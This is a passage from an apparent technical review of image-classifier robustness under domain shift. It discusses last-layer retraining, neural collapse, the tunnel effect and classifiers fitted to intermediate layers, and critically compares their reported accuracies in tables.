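Refitting the last layer, even on images that show the shift, does not always match retraining the whole network. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and refitted its final classifier on Stylized ImageNet, which replaces the original textures with a painting-like style. This raised the network's shape bias, the share of images with conflicting shape and texture that it classifies by shape, from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the stylized images gave 81.4%. This gap deserves more weight than the Waterbirds results for questions about new domains, because a change of style is closer to the shifts in PACS than a change of background is.

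The refit came closer to matching full-network training when the training data combined ordinary and stylized images. On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, the original network scored 23.8%, the refit 27.2% and the fully trained network 27.6%. Both the refit and the fully trained network still misclassified almost three quarters of the images, so the final classifier was hardly the main obstacle there.

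Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to the classification of skin lesion photographs as benign or malignant. Their collection has 17,881 benign and 2,513 malignant images. Coloured patches are visible on the skin in 8,349 of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. To obtain the missing group, they pasted patches into 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images. They trained ResNet-50 networks by ERM and refitted the final classifier on a balanced set of 240 validation images.

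| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy under ERM, and that group's accuracy rose by 21 points after the refit. But benign lesions without a patch then had the lowest accuracy. Worst-group accuracy usually means the lowest accuracy of any group under each model, and by that definition it rose by only 13 points, from 64.4% to 77.7%.

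The patches may not have caused ERM's errors. If the network had taken a patch as a sign of a benign lesion, it should have classified malignant lesions less accurately with a patch than without, but the two accuracies are almost equal. Only about 12% of the training images are malignant, and this imbalance may explain most of the missed malignant lesions. DFR corrects it along with the imbalance between groups. Pasted patches may also look different from real ones. In the validation set, every pasted patch appears with a malignant lesion and every real one with a benign lesion, so the new classifier could have learned to tell the two kinds of patch apart. This would explain why, after the refit, both benign and malignant lesions are easier to classify with a patch than without.

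Le and colleagues used activation maps to see which parts of an image contributed most to a class score or to a single feature. In some benign images, the patch still contributed after the DFR refit, though less than the lesion. The refit had set 96% of the weights to zero, leaving about 80 features. Some features responded only to patches or other irrelevant areas, and others only to lesions. A third kind responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when there was one, and the refit had kept some of these.

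A feature that switches in this way is more than linearly mixed, because its response to the lesion depends on whether a patch is present. This switching is therefore the most direct evidence in these studies for entanglement in the last layer, but it rests on a few example images. If each map is scaled to its own maximum, as is common, an unchanged response to the lesion would look faint beside a strong response to a patch. Le and colleagues warn that the maps may be inaccurate and that the findings may not carry over to other data. They also leave open whether the features are at fault or logistic regression failed to select the right ones.

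## Whether the last layers lose useful information

The third diagnosis is that last-layer features contain too little information, because training discards whatever does not help separate the training classes. This differs from entanglement, in which a feature includes irrelevant information, such as when it responds to a skin lesion in some images and to a coloured patch in others.

Suppose that fur texture and ear shape both distinguish cats from dogs in photographs. A network can fit the training labels with texture alone, so its later layers can discard ear shape without raising the training loss. A line drawing has no fur texture, so a classifier would need ear shape to tell the animals apart. Last-layer features that respond only to fur can therefore fail on drawings even if they contain no information about grass, snow or other backgrounds.

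A probe for the domain should give opposite results under entanglement and information loss. In the extreme case of loss, the last layer maps every cat to the same point, so no probe of that layer can tell a cat on grass from a cat on snow. If class and domain are entangled, the features still contain some information about the domain. Testing whether an earlier layer works better does not separate the two diagnoses as clearly, because an earlier layer could help in both cases.

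### Neural collapse

The best-known evidence that training discards information comes from networks that researchers train for a long time. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks from three families (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image data sets. They continued for 300 to 350 passes through the data, well beyond the point where the networks classified practically every training image correctly. In this late phase, four things happened together:

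1. The last-layer features of all training images in a class converged to their average, the class mean.
2. The class means moved as far apart as possible, at equal distances from their common centre and at equal angles to each other. Two classes end up on opposite sides of the centre, and ten classes at angles of about 96 degrees.
3. The weights of the final classifier lined up with the class means.
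4. The network came to choose the class whose mean was nearest to the image's features.

Papyan and colleagues call this neural collapse. They track the first property, NC1, by comparing the variation within classes with the variation between them. Let $h_{i,c}$ be the features of image $i$ in class $c$, $\mu_c$ the mean of that class and $\mu_G$ the mean of all images. With $C$ classes of equal size, the two covariance matrices and the measure are

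$$\Sigma_W=\operatorname*{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top,\qquad \Sigma_B=\operatorname*{Ave}_{c}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top,\qquad \frac{1}{C}\operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big).$$

The dagger marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts $\Sigma_B$ in the directions where the class means differ and is zero in all others. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) uses a simpler ratio, the average squared distance of images from their class mean divided by the average squared distance of class means from the global mean.

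The earlier example, with the animal $y$ and the ground $d$ each coded as $+1$ or $-1$, shows what these measures register.

| Features | Cat on grass | Cat on snow | Dog on grass | Dog on snow | Simple ratio | NC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2y+d$ | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| $2y+0.1d$ | 2.1 | 1.9 | −1.9 | −2.1 | 0.0025 | 0.00125 |
| $2y$ | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| $(2y,\; d)$ | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | (−2, 1) | (−2, −1) | 0.25 | 0 |

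In the first row, the class means are 2 and −2, so the variance between classes is 4. Each image is 1 away from its class mean, so the variance within classes is 1. The simple ratio is therefore 1/4, and NC1 is half that because there are two classes.

Both measures fall by a factor of 100 from the first row to the second, but the four values still differ, so a precise enough nonlinear probe could identify the ground every time. The information is gone only in the third row. A network that is still collapsing has shrunk such distinctions but not erased them.

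In the last row, NC1 is zero even though the second feature stores the ground perfectly, because the pseudoinverse leaves out every direction in which the class means do not differ. With 512 features and ten classes, the means differ in at most nine directions, so NC1 can be low while the other 503 hold a lot of information. The simple ratio includes those directions too.

The third property bears on the view that only the final classifier is wrong. If the classifier's weights follow the class means of the training images' features, and those features no longer vary within each class, the same images provide little information for refitting it. This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that refitting works better with images not used to train the network. But full collapse may be uncommon in their setting, since Hill and colleagues saw no sign of it within the usual length of training.

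### What collapse does to new images and new tasks

Papyan and colleagues regard collapse as beneficial. Training beyond zero error raised test accuracy by a median of 0.35 percentage points and made the networks more robust to small adversarial changes to an image. On ImageNet, however, only the VGG network improved. The ResNet lost about 1 point and the DenseNet lost 2.7. All the test images came from the training distribution, so these results provide little evidence about new domains.

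Hui and colleagues distinguished collapse on training images from collapse on new images, which would be a far stronger property. If every new image landed on the point for its correct class, even a network trained on ten images would allow the best possible classification. In their experiments with ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five data sets, the variation within classes became very small for training images in many cases, but never for test images. Increasing the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000 reduced this variation in the test images but increased it in the training images.

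The compact clusters of neural collapse are thus mainly a property of images the network has already fitted. The definition does not cover where a network trained only on photographs will place sketches, which are new to it.

Hui and colleagues also explain how full collapse would harm a later task. Suppose a network learns to sort the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, such as animals and objects. If the features of every image, including new ones, collapse to one of two points, a classifier using those features can separate the two groups but not the five classes within each. It can do no better than pick one of the five classes for each group, so its accuracy on the original ten classes cannot exceed 20%.

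To test a milder version, they trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish four kinds of animal from four kinds of vehicle and saved copies of the network during training. They then fine-tuned each copy on the eight separate classes. Copies whose training features had collapsed more were less accurate on the new task. A similar experiment with odd and even handwritten digits gave the same result. But the copies with more collapse had also trained for longer, and longer training changes a network in other ways that could make it harder to adapt. Fine-tuning also changed every layer, so the experiment did not measure what the frozen last-layer features still contained.

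The later paper *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) reports that less collapse in a layer improves transfer to other data sets, while more collapse makes it easier to recognize that an image belongs to none of the training classes. Its method therefore uses a penalty to discourage collapse in the main part of the network and enforces collapse in an additional part on top. Because the study changes the amount of collapse directly, it is better evidence that collapse itself affects transfer, though the new tasks again involve new classes.

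### Which of several useful features survives

In domain generalization, the classes stay the same across domains, so a network that only has to recognize the class "animal" never has to distinguish a frog from a horse. Keeping several features that indicate the class matters more, because a new domain may lack one of them.

*What Shapes Feature Representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) used artificial images in which how well attributes such as shape, texture and colour predicted the label was controlled. When two features predicted the label equally well, the trained network mainly represented the one that a linear classifier could decode more easily from the untrained network. Training strengthened the features needed for the task and partly suppressed the others. In some cases, an easier feature suppressed a harder one that predicted the label better.

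The last layers therefore lose information selectively, and the feature they keep may be the wrong one for a new domain. If colour is easier to decode than shape and both predict the label in training, the network may keep colour and neglect shape. The failed refit on cars and trucks in the Dominoes images is consistent with this pattern, since the digit above them was the easier cue. The same network can then have both problems: it gives weight to a domain-specific feature and lacks the class feature that could replace it. However, suppression was only partial, so a feature that is hard to find in the last layer may still be there in weaker form.

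### The tunnel effect

Papyan and colleagues define neural collapse in terms of the last-layer features. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) asked where in the network the compression begins. They hypothesize that sufficiently large networks split into two parts. The first, the extractor, builds features from which a linear classifier can predict the class. The second, the tunnel, compresses these features, adds little to accuracy on the training distribution and makes the features worse for other data.

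They trained three kinds of network: multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have no convolutions; VGGs, which stack convolutions without residual connections; and ResNets. The images, each 32 by 32 pixels, came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures to the images of CIFAR-10. They fitted a linear probe to each layer and placed the start of the tunnel where the probe reached 95% or 98% of the network's final accuracy.

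| Network | Layers | Training data | Start of tunnel (95%) | Start of tunnel (98%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 13 | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CINIC-10 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

In VGG-19, more than half of the layers belong to the tunnel. The boundary is less clear in ResNet-34, where changing the threshold by three percentage points moves it by nine layers on CIFAR-10.

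Numerical rank measures compression by roughly counting the independent directions in which the features vary noticeably. In the MLP and the VGG, it fell along the tunnel to about ten, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. Features of images in the same class moved closer together while the class means moved apart, as in neural collapse. But the rank in the deeper VGG layers fell within the first 75 training steps, so this compression does not depend on a long terminal phase of training.

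The network's accuracy depends on the tunnel's layers, even though probe accuracy hardly improves from one to the next. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset these layers to their initial weights, accuracy dropped sharply, although training had changed those weights much less than the extractor's.

### The loss of accuracy along the tunnel

To measure the effect on other data, Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted linear probes to ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most of these experiments, probe accuracy peaked at the last layer before the tunnel, then declined along with the numerical rank. The pattern also held from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and for several other data sets. The decline was steeper in ResNets without residual connections.

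An experiment on forgetting shows the size of the loss most clearly. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. To test what remained of the first task, they retrained a linear classifier on that task's images. Its accuracy was 74.4% when it used the updated extractor's output directly, but only 56.1% when that output first passed through the tunnel from the first task.

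A linear probe can miss information that is in nonlinear form, and it can also miss information that the later layers have left with very low variance. Masarczyk and colleagues count a direction towards the numerical rank only if its variance is at least a thousandth of the largest. A direction below that threshold can still have a standard deviation up to about 3% of the largest, and probes trained for a fixed 30 passes without rescaling the features may make poor use of it. The experiments therefore show that useful information becomes harder to read linearly, which is enough to harm the final classifier. They don't show whether a better probe could recover that information.

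The tunnel began at about the fourth layer in MLPs of different depths, so additional layers only made it longer. Wider layers often shortened the extractor, but not consistently in ResNet-34. Training on more classes lengthened the extractor. In ResNet-34, it ended at layer 21 with the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and at layer 30 with 30 classes from CIFAR-100. With all 100 classes, it ended only one layer later, which is no more than the difference between repeated runs of some experiments. The number of training images seemed to matter less, since the extractor in VGG-19 ended at the same layer on CIFAR-10 and the much larger CINIC-10.

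### How general the effect is

Small images and few classes are unusual conditions for a modern network. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) varied image size and the number of classes across 64 networks and fitted 8,604 linear probes. Most of the networks were trained on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and the rest on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. For each network, they used eight other data sets, including flowers, birds, pets and aircraft.

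They also changed the definition of the tunnel, because accuracy on the training distribution can be a poor guide to where the loss begins. In one VGG trained on small images, the probe reached 95% of its final accuracy at layer 14, while accuracy on other data had been falling since layer 9. Harun and colleagues instead compare the best layer for the new data with the last-layer features. If $a_m$ is the accuracy of the best layer's probe and $a_p$ that of the last-layer probe, the share of performance retained is

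$$r = 100 \times \frac{a_p}{a_m}.$$

An $r$ of 100 means no earlier layer did better. Because $a_m$ is the highest of many measurements, chance alone tends to push $r$ a little below 100, so it makes sense that they treat anything above 95% as a negligible tunnel.

By this measure, 39 of the 64 networks had a strong tunnel, retaining less than 80% on average. Another 13 had a medium tunnel, eight had a weak one, and four had practically none. These shares depend on which networks were selected, and half of them were trained without data augmentation.

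Harun and colleagues compared matched pairs of experiments to see what makes the difference. They report Cliff's delta, the probability that a random result from one group exceeds a random result from the other, minus the probability of the reverse. They call an effect small from 0.147, medium from 0.33 and large from 0.474.

| Change | Performance retained | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random crops and flips | 64.3% → 78.4% | 0.370 |
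| 10 → 100 classes (CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100) | 35.8% → 73.4% | 0.758 |
| VGG with 11 → 17 layers | 89.2% → 69.4% | 0.539 |
| Adding pooling in the first two stages of a VGG | 84.4% → 64.9% | 0.531 |
| 3-by-3 → 7-by-7 filters in the first layer (VGG → ResNet-18) | 76.7% → 66.7% | 0.306 |
| More parameters per training image (VGG → ResNet-34) | 87.2% → 62.8% | 0.680 |

The first, third and fourth rows isolate a change fairly well, but the last two compare different architectures. A ResNet-34 differs from an 11-layer VGG in depth, residual connections and first-layer filters as well as in number of parameters. The large value in the last row therefore does not contradict Harun and colleagues' joint analysis of all the variables, in which the ratio of parameters to images played a minor role. For this measure, that analysis ranked the number of classes first, augmentation second, and the choice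 between convolutional networks and vision transformers last.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain different images, so something other than the number of classes could also explain the second row. A cleaner experiment by Harun and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They always trained on 10,000 ImageNet-100 images, whether divided among 10, 50 or 100 classes, and more classes greatly weakened the tunnel. Adding images while keeping the number of classes at 100 had a much smaller effect. A likely reason is that a network with more classes to separate can discard fewer distinctions.

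Higher resolution had only a small effect on the share retained, with a delta of 0.198 between images of 32 by 32 and 224 by 224 pixels, but this average combines large effects in opposite directions. Without augmentation, ResNet-18 retained 41.3% with small images and 80.8% with large ones, while a small vision transformer fell from 95.3% to 63.6%. The ResNet result may be related to the size of its feature maps. ResNet-18 halves the width and height of an image five times, so an image 32 pixels wide is reduced to a single position by the fourth stage. The finding that early pooling strengthens the tunnel is consistent with this explanation.

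Harun and colleagues therefore revised the hypothesis to say that the extractor gets longer as the training data become more diverse, and that with enough diversity the tunnel disappears. They count the number of classes, augmentation and resolution all as diversity, though these may work in different ways. The revision also leaves out depth and pooling, although both had large effects.

They also failed to reproduce the result on forgetting. With ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, fine-tuning recovered more of the first task with the tunnel than without it (51.4% versus 45.6% for small images, and 57.2% versus 52.5% for large ones). The later layers in these networks evidently contained useful information for the first task. So a layer can be part of the tunnel, as Masarczyk and colleagues define it, without being harmful.

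### From new classes to new domains

Most of these experiments test transfer to different classes, which demands more of the features than recognizing the same classes in a new style. Training a network to recognize aircraft as one class doesn't require it to keep the details that distinguish one aircraft model from another, but it does require some feature that identifies aircraft. When the classes stay the same and only the domain changes, the only useful class features the last layers might have lost are those that were redundant in training, like the cats' ears.

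The results for individual data sets support this distinction. Masarczyk and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on several other data sets, and accuracy fell least on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10 but takes its images from ImageNet.

Harun and colleagues tested a widely used ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The best layer's accuracy is the last layer's accuracy divided by the share retained.

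| New data | Accuracy, last-layer features | Share retained | Accuracy, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 97.3% | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 47.0% | 92.0% | 51.1% |
| Birds (200 species) | 45.7% | 73.9% | 61.8% |
| Flowers (102 kinds) | 60.0% | 65.7% | 91.4% |
| Aircraft (100 types) | 17.2% | 37.3% | 46.2% |

The last layers of this network lose most of what a linear classifier needs to tell aircraft types apart. On ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the training classes in other styles, using an earlier layer gains only about 4 points. ImageNet-R is the closest match to domain generalization in these experiments, and the small gain suggests a modest loss. Newer networks lost even less on ImageNet-R, where a supervised ConvNeXt retained 98.2% and a supervised vision transformer retained 95.6%.

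Training conditions matter here too. Harun and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from random weights on ImageNet-100. On ImageNet-R, these networks retained between 36.4% (small images without augmentation) and 85.8% (large images with augmentation). At least half of the ImageNet-R classes were new to the networks, so the loss reflects a change of classes as well as a change of style.

All of these probes were trained on images from the new data set, so they don't test whether a good classifier can be found without such images. For ImageNet-R, that seems to be a larger problem than the information lost in the last layers. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted a ResNet-50's final classifier on ordinary and stylized photographs, it reached only 27.2% accuracy on ImageNet-R, compared with 47.0% for the probe trained on ImageNet-R itself. The comparison is rough because the two networks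 may have been trained differently and the classifiers may have chosen among different numbers of classes. But the gap of about 20 points is much wider than the 4 points gained by probing the best layer instead of the last.

Experiments on PACS usually combine conditions that should favour a tunnel with others that should prevent one. With only seven classes, a network has little need to keep fine distinctions, but it starts from ImageNet weights and trains on large images, usually with augmentation. When Rosenfeld and colleagues refit the classifier on images from every domain, it usually matched end-to-end training, which suggests that the loss of useful information is limited in such cases. They did not fit the same classifier to earlier layers, so their results rule out a severe loss of class information in most of their tests, but not a smaller one.

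## Classifiers trained on one intermediate layer

Most experiments on the tunnel effect tested networks on new classes. Uselis and Oh kept the classes the same and changed the images, for example by adding noise or changing how often a class appears on a certain background. They fitted a linear classifier to each layer of a frozen network and compared the best earlier layer with the last layer. An earlier layer should add little over a refitted final classifier if the last-layer features are adequate, but it should do better if the last layers entangle class and domain or lose class information.

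### How the method works

Uselis and Oh, who presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, call their classifiers intermediate layer classifiers (ILCs). The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a trained network, usually a published one, and freeze its weights.
2. Flatten the output of each layer into one long vector and fit a linear classifier to it, trying several learning rates and strengths of an $\ell_1$ penalty.
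3. Keep the earlier layer whose classifier is most accurate on a separate set of images. The last-layer features are not a candidate, because they serve as the comparison.
4. To classify a new image, run the network only up to the chosen layer and apply that layer's classifier.

Uselis and Oh use "few-shot" and "zero-shot" loosely. The terms normally mean learning from a handful of examples and from none. In their few-shot setting, the classifiers learn from OOD images, sometimes thousands of them. For each type of corruption in CIFAR-10-C, they learn from 5,000 images with the same corruption as the test images. In the zero-shot setting, the classifiers learn only from the network's own training images, but OOD images still determine which layer is used.

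| Setting | Images for fitting the classifiers | Images for choosing the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, all data | All OOD images outside the test set | The test set |
| Few-shot, limited data | Part of these OOD images | The rest of them |
| Zero-shot | The network's training images | OOD images outside the test set (for the ImageNet variants, the test set) |

The few-shot results show how well a classifier can predict the class from each layer's features. The zero-shot results are evidence about whether developers can find a good classifier without training it on images that show the shift.

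### Average pooling as a layer

The best layer is often the one directly before the last-layer features, so it matters what that layer is. In their main text, Uselis and Oh describe a ResNet layer as a unit of convolutions with a residual connection and count eight of them, which suggests the eight residual blocks of ResNet-18. But their appendix lists eight different components for both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50: the first convolution, a normalization step with ReLU, max pooling, the four stages and average pooling. The sizes they give for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fit this second count:

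| Layer | Numbers per image | What this matches |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8,192 | Stage 2: 128 maps of 8 × 8 |
| 6 | 4,096 | Stage 3: 256 maps of 4 × 4 |
| 7 | 2,048 | Stage 4: 512 maps of 2 × 2 |
| 8 | 512 | The averages of the stage 4 maps |

Layer 7 therefore holds the feature maps before averaging, and layer 8 holds their averages. A linear classifier on layer 7 can reproduce any linear classifier on layer 8 by giving every position in a map the same weight. It can also give the positions different weights, which is impossible after averaging. If layer 7 does better than layer 8, the last convolutional blocks cannot be the reason, because both layers come after them.

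Uselis and Oh report that classifiers trained on layer 7 did better than those trained on layer 8 on every data set, whether or not OOD images were used to fit them. As they argue, this is evidence against the last-layer features, but it does not support Ballas and Diou's claim that the final convolutional layers cause the entanglement. Testing that claim requires comparing layer 7 with layer 6 or earlier layers.

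### Results with labelled images of the shift

With all OOD data available, features from the best earlier layer outperformed last-layer features. A vision transformer (ViT) processes an image as a sequence of patches and has no convolutional stages.

| Data set | ResNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | +16.8 points | +1.1 points |
| CIFAR-10-C | +6.3 points | +1.3 points |
| CIFAR-100-C | +1.6 points | −0.2 points |
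| MultiCelebA (worst group) | +6.3 points | – |

These figures favour the earlier layers somewhat, because the layer was chosen using the test set. If seven layers were equally good and chance shifted each measured accuracy independently, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest-scoring layer would look about 1.4 points better than it is. A bias of this size could account for most of the ViT's gains and for the ResNet's gain on CIFAR-100-C, but not for the larger gains.

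The gain on Colored MNIST fits the view that the last layers lose class information. The labels in this version mark whether a digit is at least 5, and some training labels are deliberately wrong, so colour predicts them better than shape does. In the ResNet-18, the classifier worked best when trained on features from stage 3. On Kirichenko and colleagues' version, refitting the final classifier also did not fully correct for a very strong correlation. An earlier layer seems to hold much of the shape information that the last-layer features lack, at least in linear form.

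On Waterbirds, a linear classifier trained on layer 7 reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.0%, compared with 93.9% for layer 8. A refitted final classifier can therefore use nearly everything that a linear classifier finds one layer earlier.

Uselis and Oh also varied the amount of OOD data used to fit the classifiers. With 3% of it or less, the advantage of the best earlier layer was 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA. The advantage was larger with less data on these three data sets, but smaller on the others. With a quarter of the data, it was 12 points on Colored MNIST, 3.6 on CIFAR-10-C and 1.0 on CIFAR-100-C. The change in how they chose the layer may explain part of this decrease.

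These experiments also used more OOD data than the percentages suggest, because the images left out of the fitting were used to choose the layer. The smallest group in the Waterbirds validation set has 133 images, so a balanced set of four groups has 532. Three percent of that is 16 images, and the other 516 were available for choosing the layer and the settings. A developer with 532 labelled images would do better to fit the final classifier on most of them.

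### The comparison with deep feature reweighting

Uselis and Oh compared their classifiers with DFR, which refits the final classifier on group-balanced images. For this comparison, they chose the layer without using the test set. They used held-out OOD images or, when they fitted the classifier on all the data, the same images they fitted it on. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Data set | Share of OOD data for fitting | DFR | Best earlier layer |
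|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75% | 92.2% | 93.0% |
| Waterbirds | 100% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| CelebA | 54% | 87.9% | 89.2% |
| CelebA | 100% | 88.6% | 89.7% |
| MultiCelebA | 20% | 73.9% | 79.0% |
| MultiCelebA | 100% | 76.4% | 79.6% |

With all the data, the 0.1-point difference on Waterbirds is much smaller than the reported deviations of 0.4 and 0.5 points. The 1.1-point gain on CelebA is also uncertain, because DFR results vary by more than that. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) reports 87.0% on CelebA from its own implementation of DFR and 89.4% from earlier work.

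The advantage on MultiCelebA is clearer, since the deviations are only 0.2 points. The earlier layer also gave a higher score than the 77.9% from a method by Kim and colleagues, which trains a whole network to avoid several shortcuts at once. An earlier layer may help more when there are several spurious attributes, because the last-layer features have lost more, but one data set is too little to establish this.

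Uselis and Oh do not explain why the MultiCelebA advantage is 6.3 points in their first comparison and 3.2 points in this one. The different ways of choosing the layer can hardly explain the gap, because the earlier layer scored 79.5% when the test set guided the choice (layer 6) and 79.6% in the table. The last-layer results must therefore differ. Subtracting the 6.3-point gain from 79.5% gives about 73.2% for the plain refit, while DFR scored 76.4%. DFR in its original form rescales the features and averages ten fits, which might account for those 3 points. If so, about half of the larger gain came from a weaker way of fitting the last-layer classifier.

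### Results with the original training images only

The zero-shot differences are much larger. The following table shows worst-group accuracies for the network's own classifier and for classifiers fitted or retrained without OOD images.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Original network (ERM) | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Last-layer features, refitted | 79.4% | 56.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% |
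| Best earlier layer | 87.1% | 82.0% |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 88.5% | 88.8% |

On MultiCelebA, refitting the last layer gave 20.8%, while the best earlier layer gave 46.0%. Just Train Twice trains a second network with more weight on the images the first one got wrong. Correct-N-Contrast also trains a new network, using a loss that makes the features of same-class images more similar even when their spurious attributes differ. It had the highest scores, by a wide margin on CelebA. The earlier layer's lead over Just Train Twice is within the reported deviations of 0.8 and 1.1 points, but Uselis and Oh achieved it without changing any of the network's weights.

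Almost all of the Waterbirds gain comes from using features from before the average pooling. Layer 7, the last layer before pooling, scored 86.7%, 0.4 points below the best layer's 87.1%. In a ResNet-50 with standard image sizes, layer 7 has 100,352 numbers per image, while the last-layer features have 2,048. Before averaging, a classifier can give more weight to the positions where birds usually appear than to the edges of the picture. Averaging linearly mixes the bird's contribution with the background's, but the high few-shot score of the last-layer features shows that a classifier can separate them when it has suitable training images.

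Kirichenko and colleagues found that refitting the final classifier also works less well on images that the network has already fitted. Few errors remain on these images, so the classifier has little reason to put less weight on the background. In earlier layers, the network has not yet separated these images by class as thoroughly. Uselis and Oh similarly suspect that the last-layer features are too specialized to the training images, possibly because the network memorized the minority groups.

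LaBonte and colleagues provide a check on this explanation because they refitted the final classifier on half of the validation set, which the network had not seen. They did this once with the original class proportions and once with balanced classes, without balancing the groups.

| Images for refitting the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Training images (Uselis and Oh) | 79.4% | 56.0% |
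| New images, original class proportions (LaBonte and colleagues) | 88.0% | 41.9% |
| New images, balanced classes (LaBonte and colleagues) | 92.6% | 73.7% |

The higher scores on Waterbirds are inconclusive because the refit learned from OOD validation images, which show each kind of bird equally often on land and on water. CelebA is the better test because its validation set has nearly the same group proportions as its training set. Using new images did not help on CelebA without class balancing, so memorization is unlikely to be the main reason for the last layer's low score. Balancing the classes improved the score substantially, but it was still about 8 points below the best earlier layer's 82.0%. This gap is approximate because the two studies fitted their classifiers differently.

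Hair colour may also be unusually easy to read from an early layer. CelebA's photographs are cropped to put faces in roughly the same place, so a classifier with separate weights for each position can detect light pixels where the hair usually is. In Uselis and Oh's experiments, a classifier trained on layer 5, the output of stage 2, already reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.6%. Recognizing a cat from its whiskers requires more combining of simple patterns, so the result for blond hair may not carry over to animals or objects.

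### Noise and new styles

Uselis and Oh trained the classifiers on clean CIFAR images and tested them on images with the strongest level of each corruption. On CIFAR-10-C, the best earlier layer raised average accuracy by 2 to 5 points in every network, including several ResNets, DenseNets and a ViT. On CIFAR-100-C, the gains were 3 points for ResNet-18 and 1 point for the ViT.

Changes of style are closer to domain generalization, and here the gains were smallest. Uselis and Oh trained the classifiers on ordinary ImageNet photographs and averaged the results over several architectures:

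| Test images | Number of classes | Average gain over the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | 16 | about 2 points |
| Conflicting shape and texture | 16 | about 2 points |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that networks often misclassify) | 200 | 0.91 points |
| ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions) | 200 | 0.34 points |

The researchers chose the layer for each set using its test images, because they considered the sets too small to split. Choosing this way could produce gains of a few tenths of a point by chance, so the ImageNet-R results are compatible with no benefit. The researchers suggest that the gains are larger for silhouettes and conflicting cues because a network has to rely more on shape there.

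Harun and colleagues found a gain of about 4 points on ImageNet-R when they trained a ResNet-50's probes on ImageNet-R images. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that an earlier layer can contain extra information about drawings that a classifier trained only on photographs does not learn to use. For this shift, access to the earlier layer did little to help find a good classifier.

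### Whether the number of features explains the gains

Earlier layers usually have many more features than the last one, and a linear classifier with more inputs has more ways to separate the classes. Uselis and Oh tested this explanation on CIFAR-10-C with ResNet-18. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each layer's features to the 512 directions in which they varied most. They then fitted the classifiers to OOD images as before.

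| Layer | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy with 512 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (stage 2) | 74.3% | 71.4% |
| 6 (stage 3) | 75.3% | 74.6% |
| 7 (stage 4) | 70.4% | 71.3% |
| 8 (after averaging) | 69.9% | 69.9% |

Layer 6 was still the best, and its advantage over layer 8 fell only from 5.4 to 4.7 points, so the number of features explains little of the gain on this data set. The table is also the paper's most direct evidence against the last convolutional blocks. With equal numbers of inputs, accuracy falls by 3.3 points from stage 3 to stage 4 and by another 1.4 points with averaging.

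Uselis and Oh did not repeat the control on the other data sets. The control would matter most for Waterbirds, where the best result without OOD images came from a layer with about 50 times as many features as the last layer.

### Lost information or information that is hard to read

To check whether the last-layer features hold useful information in nonlinear form, Uselis and Oh also trained nonlinear probes with one hidden layer of 512 units. The results for ResNet-18, again with OOD images for fitting, were as follows:

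| Layer | CIFAR-10-C, linear | CIFAR-10-C, nonlinear | CIFAR-100-C, linear | CIFAR-100-C, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74.6% | 75.1% | 30.4% | 34.1% |
| 6 | 75.7% | 75.7% | 42.7% | 41.2% |
| 7 | 70.8% | 71.3% | 45.0% | 45.8% |
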